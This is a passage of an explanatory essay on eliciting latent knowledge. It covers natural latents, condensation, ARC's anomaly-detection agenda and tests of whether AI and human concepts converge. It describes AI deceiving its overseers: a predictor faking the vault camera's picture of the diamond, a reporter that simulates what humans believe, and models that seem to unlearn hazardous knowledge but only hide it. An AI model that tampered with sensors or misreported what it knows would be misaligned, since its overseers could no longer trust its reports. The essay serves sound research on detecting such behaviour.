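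That August they announced a proof of their own. Its first step replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random based on one of the observed parts, as if someone looked at the mirror and then guessed a temperature. They believed they had shown that this step kept the errors small, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found counterexamples. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports that the error from this step can be unboundedly large in some cases. The post still describes the overall conjecture as likely to be true, based on numerical evidence, and suggests that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

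Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observed parts with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. The failed proof would have given a factor of 9. Others soon lowered the factor to 96, again with AI help, and someone used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for more than two parts. The factor can't be lowered below about 1.95.

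These factors matter in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows the deterministic one an error of almost 1.8 bits, which is too much to be useful for a yes-or-no question about a diamond. A factor of 96 allows less than 0.1 bits. Lorell considered the proof unfit to write out in prose and hopes for a simpler one that also shows how to construct the deterministic latent. The translation theorem does not depend on this result, because it applies to latents that are already deterministic.

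### Condensation

A natural latent puts everything the observed parts share into a single variable. For the vault, that variable could again mix the diamond with the wall and the lighting. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also addresses when two models will share concepts, but it allows many latents, each relevant to only some of the observations.

Abram Demski explains the idea in a review, *Condensation* (2025), by imagining an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of fetched text small. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explained differential equations, a clerk helping a guest who asked about both subjects would fetch that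 explanation twice. Putting it in its own notebook with both tags avoids the duplication. Good organization therefore separates out the information that different questions share.

In the mathematical version, observed variables replace questions and latents replace notebooks. For any set of observed variables, the score adds up the entropy of every latent that contributes to at least one of them, counting only the entropy that remains once the more widely shared latents are known. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observed variables in the set, and a perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set. In the coin example, the bias is a latent that contributes to every flip, and each flip also has its own latent for whatever the bias doesn't determine.

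Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, try this on 36 points in four clusters, which are arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets of points. A model with latents for the centers of the groups and clusters, and for the clusters' common shape, scores much better. This again works because of redundancy, since one or two points are enough to estimate where a cluster is.

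Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match. A latent in one model, together with all the more widely shared latents above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other model, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. They also show how to build natural latents from an approximate condensation, though in general each of these can be recovered only from all but one of the observed parts, not from each part alone.

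Condensation looks better suited than a single natural latent to picking out the diamond, because it keeps concepts separate. But Demski notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so the encrypted video would be as much of a problem for condensation.

Eisenstat discusses further difficulties in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). In one example, a model of a visual scene has one latent for a tree's overall position and smaller latents for its branches. These separate cleanly if the tree is much larger than its branches, but if the scales are close, it becomes unclear which information belongs to which latent. In a random walk, two reasonable models can divide the path at different points, so that each latent in one model depends on a few latents in the other. An owner's concept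 of the diamond might likewise correspond to several of the predictor's latents. Eisenstat also sees reasons to doubt that the colors at different points of a visual scene, which are the kind of data a vault camera records, will usually admit the strong kind of condensation he defines.

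## Do humans and AI systems share the concepts that matter?

The translation theorem gives conditions under which a predictor's latents must determine a person's concept of a diamond, but it can't show that the predictors people build will meet them. Wentworth is betting that they mostly will, whereas ARC designed its worst-case standard to avoid depending on such bets.

### What each side assumes

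ARC's reporter needs human labels from the start, whereas Wentworth's search uses only the predictor's probabilities. After the search, people recognize one of the resulting parts as the diamond.

ARC assumes that the predictor knows where the diamond is, but not that it thinks in anything like human concepts. ARC will therefore reject a proposal over a single consistent story in which the predictor has alien concepts and the proposal fails. Wentworth assumes that the diamond will show up as redundant information that humans and AIs both use. His proposal would fail only if people actually trained a predictor with alien concepts, though they might not find out until they had trained it.

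One reader objected that ELK is hopeless if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex. Christiano replied that the translator can grow without limit as the predictor grows and still always be less complex than the predictor, perhaps 0.1% as complex. Since the predictor's knowledge is only what it uses to make forecasts, the translator shouldn't have to be much more complex than the forecasting part of the predictor, plus an allowance for the human's own model. Training the two together might then take little more compute than training the predictor alone. Even if an honest reporter requires little extra compute, training could still produce a human simulator instead.

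### Gliders

In 2022, ARC began looking for structure inside the predictor too. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the approach, and *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple case.

Some scientists watch the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The scientists have never seen the cells and have only a model that reproduces the sensor readings by filling a grid at random and running the rules.

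ARC would have a computer search for an argument that explains why the model produces the correlation. Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain it. A better argument is that a glider sometimes forms by chance (with a probability of about 0.004% per cell), usually meets nothing on its way, and so sets off A and then B. That predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is too low but 40 times the rate expected from coincidence. To classify a new case, the computer checks whether the steps of the argument took place, so nobody has to recognize the five cells as a glider.

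In the vault example, the argument would be that the cameras show a diamond because there is one in front of them. A faithful recording of the diamond played on a screen passes Wentworth's test, because the predicted video has the right statistics. But ARC's method should flag it, because the model would predict that video for a different reason.

However, ARC's method may flag anything unusual. The argument assumed that gliders form by chance, so it doesn't apply if a machine that emits gliders sets off the sensors. ARC concedes that an anomaly detector would be useful but wouldn't solve ELK. It suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever made it, but isn't sure this will work.

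ARC also applies the idea to strawberries. A strawberry that a robot picks should count as real, but an atom-for-atom replica shouldn't, because its color, seeds and flavor occur together for a different reason than usual. A natural latent computed from those properties would take the same value for both. If someone can build it, ARC's concept is more useful to an owner who worries about counterfeits.

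### What Matolcsi found missing

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left skeptical of its agenda. Matolcsi (2025) points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some behavior has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so anyone explaining the model has to treat this as a brute fact. But if they may also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, their explanation will miss deception.

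The search for explanations also has limited computing power, and it might waste that power deriving a theory of gravity to connect falling apples with the Moon's orbit, even if the model never made the connection. Some explanations are also too easy. "The AI is competent, and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond" explains the video equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

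Matolcsi also expected many false alarms. If a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, the diamond stays in the vault for a completely new reason. He doubted that any method could treat this case as normal while still flagging tampering.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that its plans had become clearer and bolder. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely computation, using an explanation about as large as the network, and to assume only simple facts about the data. If this works, it addresses the first two complaints. In a later overview, ARC describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner" and admits that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen.

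The overview also explains why ARC expects to have to watch a network during training. In principle, someone could scramble the finished weights so thoroughly that they revealed nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs. Scrambling would not change Wentworth's summary F, because F depends only on the predictor's distribution.

### Objections to the theory

In their 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner object that what counts as redundant depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Their example has two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. To add numbers to their example, suppose both are near −10 or both near +10, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side both are on, so the positions share about one bit of information.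 If the same system is described by the midpoint between the particles and the gap between them, the redundancy disappears, because the gap gives no information about the midpoint.

Wentworth answered that the local structure of cause and effect fixes the variables, so the sensible units are nearby patches of space and time rather than mixtures of far-apart patches. One reviewer was unconvinced, because physicists often describe many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it, which mixes all of them. The objection matters less for the vault's video, which is already divided into frames and pixels, than for whatever the predictor represents beyond the video.

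The reviewers also complained that there had been no major tests of natural abstraction almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. He replied that he had run small checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than produce a defensible proof.

Nate Soares, who had pursued the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought he oversold his results. Soares found that the resampling theorem held only for infinitely many variables, whereas there are only finitely many windows from which to learn the concept. The 2025 translation theorem largely addresses this objection because it covers finite cases and has an error bound.

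Soares's other doubt is harder to answer. He guesses that there are very many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses depends on its architecture, training and goals. The translation theorem applies only to parts of the world that both models include, so minds that track different things could still have different concepts.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, describes a problem that would remain even if the predictor did learn human concepts. If it has to predict how someone sorts objects into trees and non-trees, it benefits most from learning the procedure the person follows, which would classify a good enough fake as a tree. What the person would call a tree after years of studying biology is much less useful for predicting what they do today. Someone who searched the predictor for the human concept of a tree might therefore find a human simulator.

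Gao mainly hopes that the predictor also needs the concept of a real tree to make its predictions. The concept of a real diamond is somewhat useful to a vault predictor, at least while the diamond can affect later frames. But Gao expects AI concepts to become stranger as capabilities grow, because the ideal predictor would simulate every air molecule and need no summaries.

### If natural abstraction fails

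Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, had written that AIs don't build their thoughts from human concepts. In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considered what would follow if that were true, and thought this accounted for most of their disagreement. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, the AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they mean. Attempts to read its internals would find only loose correlations. In practice he would expect a translation to exist but to be very long, which is ARC's ontology mismatch problem.

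Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at about 10–20%, and he considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that case. His own method doesn't cover this case, which leaves a large risk. ARC wanted a worst-case solution that would cover it.

Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than Wentworth's summary. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand." He includes human values among these, but not "apple" or "gluon." By that standard, the diamond should be fairly easy to translate, but a question about whether its owner would approve of the plan should be much harder.

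### Tests on models and people

Machine learning researchers have tested a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

Gröger and colleagues (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements, since model size and the way researchers combine layers can both inflate the scores. When they corrected for this, several measures of overall similarity showed much weaker convergence. Models still tended to agree on which items are nearest to a given item, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern with a more flexible notion of distance. So two models might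 both group pictures of diamonds together but arrange everything else differently.

Agreement may also come from shared training text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four language models. Three of them reliably clustered words on related topics, but only one reliably clustered true synonyms with dissimilar spellings. This is more consistent with models learning which words occur together than with a deeper agreement about meaning, though the paper leaves the question open. If shared text is the reason, we have little reason to expect agreement about things no human has written about.

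Comparisons with people give mixed results:

| Test | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients* | 77 language models each made 35,000 similarity judgments about sets of three concepts | A model's closeness to people sometimes diverged from its scores on standard benchmarks |
| *The Grounding Gap* | 21 models produced properties of words, which the researchers sorted into categories such as sensory or social | On abstract words, the best models' correlation with people was about 0.33, against 0.91 between people |
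| *CogGym* | Models answered questions from experiments in 100 papers on human cognition | Where Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate relative to people, its answers also fit theirs better (r = 0.72) |

The divergence in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that a more capable model doesn't always have more human-like concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) also suggests this, since larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models' low scores on abstract words in that paper are also roughly what Yudkowsky's reply would predict. But both tests measure models' answers, which may differ from how the models represent the world internally.

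*CogGym* (2026) offers weak evidence against the idea that better models automatically become more alien. The confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.19 to 0.93. Gemini's answers matched people's least well on physical reasoning, the topic closest to the vault. On that topic, they explained 33% of the variation in human answers about images and 24% for video.

All these comparisons use questions that people can answer. In the vault example, an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers to such questions. Gao had warned against reading too much into such trends, because models' concepts could become more human-like for a while and then less so before the models are powerful enough to be dangerous.

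Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, assume that human and machine concepts differ. They propose inventing new words for the concepts one side lacks and teaching a model to use them. They demonstrate one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. A word for some machine concept of tampering would let an owner ask about tricks that no human has thought of. But nobody could check that word the way they can check an answer's length, by counting words.

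### Reading single neurons

Even if an AI shares our concept of a diamond, someone still has to find it in the network. Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. One famous neuron in an early image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. In a version of the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

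The cat-and-car neuron is a warning for anyone searching a predictor for the concept of a diamond. The neuron's concept was simple and people could recognize it, but they hadn't been looking for it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in language models as sparse and predictable. Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised one model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So a more capable predictor would probably take more work to interpret, even if each neuron were clear.

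At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, comes closer to ELK because it looks for information that a model has but doesn't reveal in its answers. It examines models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped to explain how. But the researchers already knew which facts to look for, unlike the owner of the vault. A neuron that fires whenever the diamond is safe in training might represent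 the diamond itself or only a picture of one.

Others doubt the field has come that far. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

### Wentworth's current plan

Wentworth still wants to read an AI's concepts, but now for more than answering questions about a diamond. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, he hopes to find a good target among the AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's planning toward it. One commenter doubted that this would work for human values, because concepts such as love and humor may be natural only for minds built like ours. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

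Wentworth calls natural latents a first foothold and says his main focus is now finding the next one. In one of his two approaches, he starts with the world and asks which summaries of a physical system are useful to any observer, as energy is for a gas. Natural latents help identify which quantities matter, but they help much less with how to represent those quantities or what laws connect them. His 2022 sketch for ELK needs such a law to follow the diamond behind the screen.

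Wentworth's second direction is to train different networks on images or video of the real world and look for whatever they all learn to represent. Ideally, he would discover how networks store the structure of their environment before knowing what that structure is, then use that knowledge to read off the concepts. He considers this direction much less developed than the first. Lorell's August 2026 proof strengthened the theory of natural latents, but it doesn't explain how a network stores them.
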